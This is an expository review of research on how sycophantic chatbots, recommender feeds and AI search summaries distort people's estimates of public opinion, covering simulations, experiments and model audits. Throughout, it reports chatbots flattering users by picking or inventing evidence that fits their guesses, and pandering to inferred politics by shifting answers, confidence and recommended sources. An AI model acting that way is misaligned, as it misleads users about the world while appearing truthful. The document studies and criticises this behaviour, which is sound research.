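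### Chatbots that choose examples to fit the user's guess

In the cases so far, the filter was in place before the person said anything. A chatbot can instead adjust what it shows in response to each message. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyzed what happens if a chatbot always picks examples that fit the user's current guess.

In their model, a user has seen some data *d*₀ and gives each possible explanation *h* a probability *p*(*h*|*d*₀). The user picks an explanation *h*\* according to these probabilities and mentions it to the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore *h*\* and reply with an example from the real world, and over many rounds the user would converge on the explanation closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot replies with an example *d*₁ drawn from the world as it would be if *h*\* were true. The user does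 not know this and updates by Bayes's rule as if *d*₁ came from the real world.

Averaged over the guesses that users might mention and the examples they might get back, the result is

E[*p*(*h*|*d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h*|*d*₀).

The average belief does not change, because the chatbot supplies each kind of example as often as the user already expected to see it. But individual users' beliefs do change. A user who mentions an explanation gets evidence for it, which makes them more likely to mention it again and get more evidence. Suppose many users each start out 60% sure of the true explanation and 40% sure of a false one. After a long enough conversation, about 60% of them will be nearly certain of the true explanation and about 40% nearly certain of the false one, so their average belief will be the same as when they started.

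This result requires the user to trust the examples as a fair sample, a mistake called selection neglect, and the chatbot to match the examples closely to the guess. The user does not have to want confirmation or make any other error in reasoning.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by asking 557 people recruited online to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The game is a variant of one the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Here the rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people first guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence, and the researchers varied how it chose these sequences.

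| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A fifth group used a chatbot with instructions to praise the participant's thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

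Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot users became slightly more confident, although 94% of them were wrong. When the chatbot showed a sequence that fit a participant's guess, the sequence was also a genuine example of the rule, so the chatbot could leave people with the wrong idea without stating anything false.

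Some of the other evidence is weaker. In the planned comparison between sequences that fit the guess and sequences that contradicted it, the share of people who discovered the rule did not differ by a statistically significant amount, although confidence differed greatly. Batista and Griffiths conclude that the ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm guesses. But for discovery rates, they treated any difference smaller than about 12 percentage points as equivalent, a generous margin when the rates are 5.9% and 8.4%. People also dropped out unevenly. Of those who saw random sequences, 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

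The task is also very different from politics, as Batista and Griffiths acknowledge. Participants had no earlier opinions about the rule and no other source of information. Applying the result to second-order beliefs requires assuming that a person who asks "Isn't everyone against the congestion charge?" gets examples of opposition in the same way that a person who guesses "increases by 2" gets 8-10-12. The experiment makes this assumption plausible but does not test it.

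### Whether perfect reasoning protects the user

A more extreme outcome is that some people have come out of long chatbot conversations dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations, rather than an experiment on people, to examine whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

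The simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user voices one of the two, with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot privately looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of favoring the true claim, and reports on one of them. With probability π, it is sycophantic and picks whatever report would most strengthen the claim the user just voiced, even if it has to invent the report. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the false claim.

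Each report can shift the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so becoming 99% confident in the falsehood takes 12 more reports for it than for the truth. An impartial chatbot produces that imbalance less than 1% of the time. When a naive user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, the failure rate rises the more often the chatbot is sycophantic, reaching 50% when it always is. A chatbot that made up random reports also misled some users, but fewer, because its errors did not depend on what the user had said.

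Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. When the user voices the falsehood, a chatbot that is always sycophantic but truthful can support it unless both facts favor the truth, which happens 36% of the time. Its reports therefore favor the falsehood 64% of the time, although only 40% of the facts do, which is equivalent to a filter with a *k* of about 2.7. When the user voices the truth, the reports favor the falsehood only 16% of the time. An undecided user voices each claim half the time, so on average 40% of the reports favor the falsehood, the same as from an impartial chatbot. But once the user by chance becomes more than about 71% confident in the falsehood, most reports will favor it, and the user's confidence will tend to keep growing.

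Chandra and colleagues also simulated informed users, who knew how the chatbot might flatter them but not how often it did. These users estimated that rate, π, from the conversation while learning about the claim. They failed much less often, and very sycophantic chatbots misled them less than moderately sycophantic ones, because constant agreement made the flattery easy to detect. When π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still failed more often than with an impartial chatbot. Informed users had more trouble with truthful sycophants than with ones that invented reports, probably because selective facts leave fewer signs of flattery.

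The title's claim about ideal Bayesians therefore covers two quite different results. The naive user updates perfectly but has a false belief about where the evidence comes from, and the high failure rates depend on that belief. An informed user, who understands the chatbot correctly, can go from 50% to 99% sure of a false claim in at most 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the values of π that the user considered possible at the start. This is because the user must see a series of reports that would be 99 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. Chandra and colleagues argue that small risks still matter at this scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Real users may also fall between the two types. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiraling.

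The simulated users also learn about the world only from the chatbot, while most people have other sources. A user judging whether most of the country opposes the congestion charge may also hear from colleagues or see a poll. Suppose a naive user is already nearly certain of the falsehood and voices it in every round to a truthful but always sycophantic chatbot. If this user also comes across one random fact from elsewhere for every reply, 52% of the combined evidence still favors the falsehood. With two such facts per reply, the share falls to 48%, and the user's confidence should gradually decline.

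## How recommender feeds change estimates of public opinion

For many chatbot users, those other sources include a recommender feed, which can distort second-order beliefs. A feed full of posts that agree with the user can make the user's side look larger, which widens the own-view gap. A feed that ranks posts by engagement can make extreme or hostile people seem more common than they are. If everyone makes this second mistake to the same degree, it affects the estimation error but not the own-view gap.

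### Feeds that agree with the user

Luzsa and Mayr (2021), in *False Consensus in the Echo Chamber*, tested whether a slanted feed widens the own-view gap. Their first experiment had 331 participants aged 18 to 35, recruited on a German university campus and from the researchers' own database of volunteers. Participants first rated their agreement with nine political statements, such as one in favor of legalizing marijuana, on a six-point scale. They then saw nine short feeds, one per topic, each with four news items adapted from German media, and picked the item they would most like to read. Software used each person's ratings to build the feeds, so that about half of the participants saw three items that agreed with them and one that disagreed, and the rest saw the reverse. Each item also showed a number of likes, either 100 to 500 or 6,000 to 19,000, and the researchers varied which side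 had more. Finally, participants estimated what percentage of the population agreed with each statement.

In a second experiment, 207 new participants saw the items one at a time. All four items on a topic now took the same side, and the like counts were lower (10 to 50, or 300 to 999) to match those typical of German news pages.

In both experiments, the gap was wider among people whose feeds agreed with them. In the second, it was 15.4 percentage points with agreeing feeds and 10.1 with disagreeing ones, a difference of 5.3 points. Luzsa and Mayr do not convert the first experiment's result into percentage points, but the same calculation gives 13.7 and 10.0, a difference of 3.8. They call the effect medium-sized because the gaps in earlier research were usually 10 to 20 points.

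The effect is small compared with the slant of the feeds. In the second experiment, a supporter with an agreeing feed saw only supportive items, and an opponent saw only critical ones. If both had taken the feed at face value, the gap between their estimates of public support would have been 100 points, or −100 with disagreeing feeds. The feeds moved the gap by about 5 points out of a possible 200. In Enke's number task, the typical participant went halfway toward the filtered sample, but those participants had no other information. Luzsa and Mayr's participants had heard about marijuana and diesel bans for years, and four news items are weak evidence of what a whole country thinks.

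Those few points may overstate the effect of an agreeing feed, because neither experiment included a balanced feed. If agreeing and disagreeing feeds have equal and opposite effects, an agreeing feed widens the gap by only two or three points compared with a balanced one. Participants also gave their estimates right after seeing the feeds, so the effect might fade within a day or build up over years of scrolling. Luzsa and Mayr did not compare the estimates with the true shares, so their results don't show whether the feeds made the estimates more or less accurate.

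In the second experiment, the gap was about 5 points narrower when the likes favored the participant's own side, a decrease about as large as the increase from items favoring that side. In the first experiment, only people interested in the topic showed this reversal, while those with little interest treated the likes as evidence of public support. Luzsa and Mayr suspect that participants saw lopsided like counts as a sign of manipulation and corrected for it, although they did not ask participants about this. If they are right, people are more suspicious of displayed popularity counts than of a one-sided choice of articles.

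Bunker and Varnum (2021), in *How strong is the association between social media use and false consensus?*, looked for the same pattern in everyday life. They asked 456 American students and 345 people recruited through the website Prolific how much time they spent on social media each day. They calculated each person's truly false consensus effect, Krueger and Clement's measure of excess projection.

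| Group and subject | Correlation with social media use | After controlling for age, gender and socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|
| Students, personality traits | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Prolific, personality traits | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Prolific, social motives | 0.12 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Prolific, political attitudes | 0.11 | 0.09 (not significant) |

Time on social media had an average correlation of 0.12 with false consensus, so it accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation. When Bunker and Varnum asked another 804 students to guess the correlation, the average guess was 0.39, and 0.44 for political attitudes. People apparently overestimate how strongly social media use is linked to echo chambers.

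Bunker and Varnum call the links small but meaningful, partly because a statistical test failed to show that they were negligible, but that failure is weak evidence that a link exists. After the controls, the political result is compatible with both a correlation of 0.20 and no correlation. It is also odd that the clearest link was with personality. If like-minded networks were responsible, the link should be strongest for politics, because people choose whom to follow far more by party than by reliability.

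The study also cannot show whether social media use increases projection or the reverse. Bunker and Varnum acknowledge that people who project more may spend more time on social media looking for agreement. Participants were also guessing about other students or other Prolific workers, not the country, and hours of use are a poor guide to what someone's feed contains. Studies that looked more closely at whom people interact with online have mixed results. In 2008 Wojcieszak found that more active members of a neo-Nazi forum projected their views more, but found no such link in a forum for radical environmentalists. In 2019 Luzsa and Mayr found more projection among people who described their online networks as like-minded, but not in a second sample.

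One possible reason for such weak results is that most feeds are less one-sided than the experimental ones. Luzsa and Mayr cite a 2016 survey in which only a minority of Facebook and Twitter users said their networks consisted mostly of like-minded people.

### A few people write most of the political posts

A feed with plenty of disagreement can still give a poor picture of the public, because most people on social media read about politics without writing about it. *The Twitter Electorate Isn't the Real Electors*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites a Pew survey from just before the 2020 US election in which about 70% of American social media users said they never or rarely posted about political and social issues, and 9% said they often did. Those 9% tended to be either strongly Democratic or strongly Republican. The German science news service idw describes a study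 of online political discussions by Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in which the most prolific commenters tended to be men with a strong interest in politics. Paying people to comment led more of them to take part, but only moderately reduced the inequality in how much people commented.

The filter formula applies directly, where *k* is the number of posts an extreme person writes for each post by anyone else. Suppose 50 of a town's 1,000 residents want to ban private cars and each writes 20 posts a month about it, while the other 950 write one each. That 5% of the town then writes 1,000 of the 1,950 posts, or 51%. If the ranking software also makes their posts twice as likely to appear, their share of what people see rises to 68%. Each post has a name on it, so a reader could avoid mistaking the share of posts for the share of residents by counting authors instead, but would need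 to keep track of hundreds of names.

*The Tip of the Iceberg*, a preprint by Oswald, Schulz and colleagues, reviews research on this gap between posting and reading and finds it across platforms, periods and cultures. According to *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025), which summarizes the preprint, the gap gives users a distorted idea of public opinion and can do the same to researchers who treat posts as a sample of it. When these researchers' findings reach the public, they can also mislead politicians and people who do not use social media.

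Oswald and colleagues argue that the prominence of extreme views may be a bigger problem than echo chambers. Iyer notes that studies showing people more opposing views have done little to reduce polarization, and that some made people hold their own views more firmly. The posting gap may be one reason. If the loudest people on the other side write most of the opposing posts, a more varied feed may mainly make users think their opponents are extreme.

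### How many users people think are hostile

Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, compared public estimates with platform data. They described an earlier study of Reddit to 295 Americans and asked them to guess its result. That study had used Google software to find comments that nine out of ten people would probably consider hateful, aggressive or disrespectful. On average, participants guessed that 38% of active accounts had posted at least one such comment over 18 months, while the study had found 3.1%. Participants also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when 8.5% had, and that 37% had shared ten or more false articles, when fewer than 0.5% had.

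The Reddit accounts that had posted toxic comments wrote 33% of all comments on the site, toxic or not. On average, each wrote about 16 times as much as other accounts. Participants' average guess for this share was close, at 38%, but they also guessed on average that 38% of accounts had posted toxic comments. They seem to have thought that toxic users posted little or no more than everyone else. Lee and colleagues suggest that people see about as much toxic content as they expect and attribute it to far too many people. The 33% figure does not establish this, because it includes the same accounts' harmless comments.

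The apparent size of the overestimate depends on what counts as toxic. Lee and colleagues reran the Reddit analysis with looser definitions and compared the results with 41%, the average guess across their three studies.

| Share of people who would find the comment toxic | Accounts with at least one such comment | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1% | 38 points |
| 80% | 13.9% | 28 points |
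| 70% | 20.6% | 21 points |
| 60% | 29.4% | 12 points |
| 50% | 33.1% | 8 points |

Under the loosest definition, people still guess too high, but by about a quarter rather than 13-fold. To check whether participants had misunderstood the strict definition, Lee and colleagues showed 185 other people 20 real comments and asked which ones the software had classified as severely toxic. These participants did well, yet they guessed that 45% of accounts had posted such comments, and all but eight overestimated the share. This makes a misunderstanding less likely, although the test would have been easy if the remaining comments were clearly harmless.

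It is less clear that feeds cause the mistake. Participants who spent more time on Reddit, or on social media in general, were not significantly less accurate. People also overestimate the size of small groups that have nothing to do with social media, apparently because they guess closer to the middle when they are unsure of a percentage. Lee and colleagues mention this tendency and suggest that negative news coverage of social media contributes. This coverage could explain why light users are about as wrong as heavy ones, since both read about online abuse.

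Their third study tested the effect of learning the true figure. Of 611 participants, some guessed the Reddit result and then read the correct answer and findings from two related studies, while the others read about how Reddit began. Those who read the correction felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the United States. Participants generally underestimated how much other Americans shared their wish for less harmful content online, a mild form of pluralistic ignorance, and the correction made these second-order beliefs more accurate. It did not make people less cynical or more trusting in general.

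This is one of the few experiments here that compares people's beliefs about what others want with what those others say they want. But it tests a correction, not a feed. Participants also read that most people never share toxic content, which comes close to telling them what to answer. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted.

### How angry other people seem

Readers can also misjudge the feelings behind individual posts. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared how outraged people said they were when tweeting with how outraged they seemed to others. According to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023), the researchers used software to find people who were tweeting about American politics, and asked those who agreed to take part how outraged or happy they had felt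 when writing. Participants had to answer within 15 minutes of posting. Later, 650 other people read the tweets and rated the writers' feelings. These readers generally saw more outrage than the writers reported, but judged happiness more accurately.

People who post tweets may not fully report how they felt. Someone who has just posted a furious tweet may say they were only concerned, which would make readers seem worse at judging emotions than they are. Readers judged happiness accurately, which is some evidence against a general problem with the ratings, though people have less reason to play down happiness.

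Readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more. Lee and colleagues found no such pattern for estimates of how many users are toxic, but they measured time on social media in general, time that may include very little politics. Both results are correlational, and people who already think their opponents are angry may seek out more political posts.

Brady and colleagues then tested how impressions of individual tweets affect beliefs about a platform's users as a whole. They showed new participants artificial feeds with either more outraged or more neutral political tweets and asked how outraged the average user was. Those who saw the angrier feed gave higher estimates and relied on a few especially angry tweets to make them. In another study, participants who had seen the angrier feed rated new outraged tweets as more socially appropriate for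 the platform. They also thought that political groups disliked each other more and held more extreme views. The participants formed these second-order beliefs from a sample that the researchers had deliberately slanted.

Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a data processing error had duplicated some observations in the first three studies. All the reported effects remained after he corrected it. He used the original data, so his reanalysis confirms the calculations but doesn't show that new participants would respond the same way.

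Goldenberg and Willer, in *Amplification of emotion on social media*, distinguish three stages at which anger can grow: when people express it, when readers interpret a single post, and when readers judge the whole group. Ranking software can amplify anger further by choosing which posts people see. Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm-mediated social learning*, argue that people naturally pay attention to moral and emotional information, and to information from their own group or prestigious people. Software that maximizes engagement therefore shows them more of this information. A chronological feed would remove the effect of ranking, but readers would still misjudge the angry posts that remained.

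### Experiments on real feeds

Experiments with artificial feeds can show that people learn about others from slanted samples, but measuring the effect of real ranking software requires changing the feeds people actually use. Researchers did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) cites two of the resulting papers, one on how feed algorithms affect "attitudes and behavior" and one on reshared posts. According to the second paper's title, reshares "do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions."

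Those are the users' own beliefs and opinions, so the lack of an effect does not show that the feeds left second-order beliefs alone.

The same caution applies to experiments that do change attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts with 9,386 adult social media users, most of whom joined in August and September 2024. Four were designed to reduce polarization and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. The experiment combined records of what people saw and did with repeated surveys of their political attitudes. The paper's main claim is that ranking can reduce polarization without reducing engagement. People might become less hostile because they no longer think their opponents are so extreme, or because they see fewer infuriating posts. Telling these explanations apart would require asking participants what their opponents believe.

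Field experiments often omit questions about beliefs because platforms record clicks but measuring beliefs requires a survey. For *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), researchers paid Facebook to show posts to about a million users. Each post already had two comments, and the researchers varied which side the comments took. They kept the number of shares equal and balanced the reactions so that only the comments would differ. The comments had the largest effect in conservative areas, where people had engaged least with the posts to begin with. Because the users did not know they were in an experiment, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment on Prolific to find out how comments affected beliefs.

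The experiment closest to the question took place on Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes how Brady and other researchers compared three feeds around the 2024 US presidential election. One ranked posts by engagement, as the major platforms do. Another showed the newest posts first. The third ranked extremely frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic lower, and constructive posts higher. The researchers analyzed about 20 million posts over two months and asked participants every week what they thought online political discussion was like and how they felt about the other party.

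According to a summary of the registered report *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, 2,000 American partisans took part in an eight-week experiment on social media feeds. The engagement feed showed people more toxic political content than the chronological feed did, and more posts that were moralizing, emotional or about conflict between groups. The redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making people enjoy the platform less. According to the summary, it also made their beliefs about social norms more accurate.

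That is direct evidence that ranking can change what people believe about others on a real platform. But those beliefs are about how people on social media discuss politics, not how many Americans support a policy. A user could learn that most people online are civil without knowing what share of the country wants a congestion charge.

The chronological feed is also a biased baseline, since it gives more space to whoever posts most. In the example of the town, removing the ranking software would reduce the car-ban campaigners' share of visible posts from 68% to 51%, but they make up 5% of the population. Comparing an engagement feed with a chronological one measures only the difference between 68% and 51%, and leaves out the gap between 51% and 5%. The redesigned Bluesky feed also addressed this second gap by giving less prominence to the most prolific users.

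## How an assistant selects, adapts and condenses information for its user

A feed chooses among other people's posts, while an assistant can also choose what to repeat from each one. When someone asks a chatbot about the congestion charge, the wording of the question, what the system has stored about the user, the sources it retrieves and the way it condenses them can each favor one side. Because the effects of these filters multiply, several slight ones can produce a large bias. If each favored a supporter's side by a factor of 1.3, the combined *k* would be about 2.9, and true support of 40% would look like 66%. Those factors are invented, and in practice some could cancel out. Researchers have measured each part of the process, but mostly in separate studies and rarely with questions about public opinion.

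### How people word their questions

People's beliefs start to narrow the information they get before any software responds. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as nuclear energy and future crime rates, then wrote a Google query to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged that 9% to 34% of the queries leaned in one direction, depending on the topic. The queries tended to lean toward what the person already believed, but the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. Among another 713 people, who each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had written their query to confirm a belief.

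Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics they tested, people's beliefs afterward differed in the direction of the phrase. For four of the topics, other participants read ChatGPT's answer to one of the same phrases. The answers acknowledged the opposing view, but readers' beliefs still differed. On three of these topics, the differences compare as follows.

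| Topic | Difference in beliefs after Google search | Difference in beliefs after ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

These figures are in standard deviations. The chatbot had a larger effect than Google on one topic, a smaller one on another and about the same on the third, so the results are not evidence that chat is worse than search. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and participants read a single prepared answer instead of having a conversation.

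The effect is smaller when people choose their own words, since most of them write fairly neutral queries. In a study of 751 people who researched the health effects of caffeine, beliefs before the search predicted beliefs afterward with a coefficient of 0.64. Among people required to use the query "caffeine health benefits and risks", the coefficient was 0.55. The direction of people's own queries explained only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. Most of the persistence had other causes, perhaps including people's existing knowledge of coffee.

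Broader answers also changed beliefs. In one study, 793 people wrote a question about how age affects mental abilities. A custom chatbot gave some of them the most relevant answer and others a balanced one of similar length. Those who got the balanced answer had a more positive view of aging afterward (3.98 against 3.40 on the rating scale) and found the answer just as useful and relevant. Leung and Urminsky interpret the difference in views as a sign that these people updated their beliefs more. They did not compare the beliefs with the facts about aging, so it is unclear whether the beliefs became more accurate.

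None of these studies asked participants what other people think, although a belief about future crime rates is close to an estimate of how often something happens. The same process could easily affect beliefs about what others believe. Someone who asks "Why does everyone hate the congestion charge?" will probably get a list of complaints, while someone who asks what people think of it may get poll results.

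Chat may encourage narrower questions than a search box. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people searched more selectively when they used a language model to learn about political topics. One possible reason is that a chat message has room for the user's opinions and assumptions, while a search query is usually only a few words. The chatbot can also carry those opinions into its next answer.

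### What the assistant knows about the user

Jain and colleagues tested how models respond when they can draw on weeks of earlier conversation. For two weeks, 38 American college students sent a study chatbot the questions they would normally send to any chatbot, an average of about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without each student's history. This history was either the full conversations or a short profile distilled from them, much like the memories that commercial chatbots store. The researchers used another model to judge whether the advice was overly agreeable, which mostly meant that it never suggested the user had done anything wrong.

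The short profiles had the largest effects, increasing agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full conversations but did not change significantly with the profile, and GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either. Some of the increase may not be due to personalization, because invented conversations unrelated to the user also made Llama 15% and Gemini 9% more agreeable.

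Advice about a quarrel with a roommate contains little information about public opinion, but Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political topics. The students rated how well each explanation reflected their own views. The explanations matched a student's views more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model could infer those views accurately from the history. GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%.

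This suggests that, with these two models, a stored note about someone's politics would probably change what they read, since the model would not have to guess their views. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) calls the possible result a virtual echo chamber. But the students rated the explanations, and the researchers did not test whether reading them changed anyone's estimate of how many people agreed.

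*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) evaluated nine models on five sets of tasks involving advice, moral judgments and debates. Personalized models were more emotionally in tune with the user, but whether they also gave up more of their independence depended on their role. A model acting as an adviser may therefore respond to a user's history differently from one acting as a debating partner.

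### Political conversations with simulated users

In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested longer political conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played users with five political identities: a right-wing populist, a mainstream conservative, a centrist, a mainstream liberal and an anti-establishment progressive. Each simulated user discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone, without stating an ideology outright. The researchers repeated each combination of identity and tone 100 times.

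The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources depending on the user's apparent politics. The effects appeared early in the conversation and were strongest with the most extreme users. The recommended sources may matter more than the agreement does for users' beliefs about what others think, because someone who follows the recommendation will keep learning about public opinion from a filtered source after the conversation ends.

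The 60% to 90% figure probably overstates what happens to ordinary users. Bisbee and colleagues instructed DeepSeek to debate the chatbot, try to change its position, and stop once it had succeeded or given up. Most people who ask about vaccines are presumably not trying to do this. A chatbot could also agree with some users while giving everyone the same answer. Three of the five simulated users believed that American elections are basically secure, so a chatbot that always took this position would agree with most of them. It would not express different levels of confidence in the same fact to different users, so the differences in confidence are better evidence of pandering.

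A Brazilian audit covered more models but used simpler conversations. La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* that researchers at the State University of Campinas tested 21 models with a left-wing user, a right-wing user and one whose politics were unstated. Every model shifted toward the user's side. Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano shifted most, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shifted least. Model size did not fully explain the differences. The user's politics affected answers about public safety and the economy more than answers about corruption, justice and democratic institutions, possibly because developers train models to be more careful about the last three topics.

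According to La Banca, the answers were factually correct but left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's views. The models therefore resemble the truthful sycophants in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, which misled users by choosing which true reports to give them. Zanoni Dias, one of the Brazilian researchers, compares the effect to social media, where a person who sees only agreement may conclude that everyone agrees with them. That conclusion would be a false second-order belief, but the audit tested only models, so it cannot show that users reach it.

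The size of the shift also depends on the baseline. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly. They varied only how the person asking described themselves, then checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of real Democrats or Republicans.

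| How the user identified themselves | Share of questions answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

On the researchers' main measure, the models moved about eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this is because the models already assume an anonymous questioner wants a liberal answer. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. In the Brazilian audit, 20 of the 21 models leaned left without information about the user. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, that condition was not a neutral baseline, and the shift toward right-wing users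 partly reflects the models' left-leaning starting point.

Their test may still overstate how much models adapt. It began with the words "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could treat as an instruction to answer in that role. A user's real history will usually contain weaker hints, and Jain and colleagues found that models often misread them.

Audits can have hundreds of simulated users ask a chatbot the same question, which would be difficult with real people. But they measure what chatbots write, not how people interpret it. A conservative who gets a conservative answer might think that most of the country agrees with them, think that only the chatbot does, or notice the flattery and discount the answer.

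### Which sources reach the answer

An assistant that searches the web also filters information through its choice of sources. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems on 11,000 real Google queries about 11 topics: GPT-4o-mini with web search, GPT-4o-mini without it, Perplexity's search with a Grok model, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of some results pages) and Google's ordinary results.

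| | Google's ordinary results | Google's AI Overviews | GPT-4o-mini with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of sources | 9–10 | 7 | 3 |
| Citations to social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Citations to encyclopedias and reference works | about 10% | about 10% | 27.3% |
| Citations to news outlets | about 2% | about 2% | 7.2% |

Google produced an AI Overview for only 58% of the queries. Huang and colleagues report a 25% overlap between the 100 websites GPT-4o-mini cited most and the 100 most common in Google's results. They divide the number of shared sites by the number of distinct sites across the two lists, so about 40 sites appear on both. By the same calculation, Google's AI Overviews and its ordinary results share about 81 sites.

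The researchers also measured how much the answers used each cited source. They split the answers into individual factual claims and used a language model to estimate whether each source supported each claim. In Google's summaries, forums and social media scored 22 percentage points below the average for the sources cited alongside them, and sources with a negative tone scored 14 points below. A Google summary can therefore cite a Reddit thread while using little of what people wrote there.

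Some of this shortfall may come from the method. Short documents also scored much lower than long ones, but Huang and colleagues found that this difference almost disappeared when they averaged over all the passages in a source instead of taking the best match. Forum posts are often short, so the same problem could affect their score.

Leaving out forums may not make people's second-order beliefs less accurate. Since a small minority writes most political posts, an assistant that ignored Reddit and cited a good national poll would give a better estimate of support for the congestion charge than one that summarized a hundred threads. An encyclopedia article is less useful for estimating support if it describes the policy but not how many people support it. The filter on negative sources is more worrying because it could hide opposition to a policy from both its supporters and its opponents.

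The answers also contained fewer expressions of doubt. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered without searching, 1.5% when it searched and 1.0% in Google's summaries. Huang and colleagues conclude that search removes hedging while preserving confident language. However, words such as "always" and "never" also became rarer, falling from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with it and 0.5% in Google's summaries. The balance shifted toward certainty only because hedging fell faster. These figures also compare AI answers with one another, so they do not show that the summaries are more confident than their sources. A comparison with the sources would matter more to readers, who might take a tentative poll finding as settled if a summary left out the hedging.

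Few readers look at the sources for themselves. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. People who saw a summary also clicked on the ordinary results about half as often as people who didn't.

The study provides little evidence about personalization. Huang and colleagues sent the same queries from one location without user profiles, and the queries date from around 2018 and mostly ask for facts. GPT-4o-mini is also now an old model. They use "answer bubble" to mean a difference between systems, not between users. If all of a system's users received the same slant, it would affect their estimation error but not the own-view gap.

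### How 55 out of 100 becomes "most"

An assistant can make a balanced set of sources look one-sided when it condenses them. Suppose it finds a thread of 100 comments about the congestion charge, with 55 in favor and 45 against, and writes "Most commenters support it." The sentence is true, but it would also be true if 95 were in favor. It also leaves out the number of comments and the reasons the other 45 object. Perhaps 20 run delivery businesses, 15 drive disabled relatives to appointments, and 10 distrust the city council.

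A reader who considers every majority between 50% and 100% equally likely would estimate that 75% of the commenters support the charge, which is 20 points too high. "Commenters are divided" would be just as true, and might suggest an even split. If a personalized assistant told supporters that most commenters support the charge and told opponents that commenters are divided, the two groups' estimates would differ by 25 points, although both descriptions were true. The political audits described above did not test this, since they did not have models summarize the same thread for different users.

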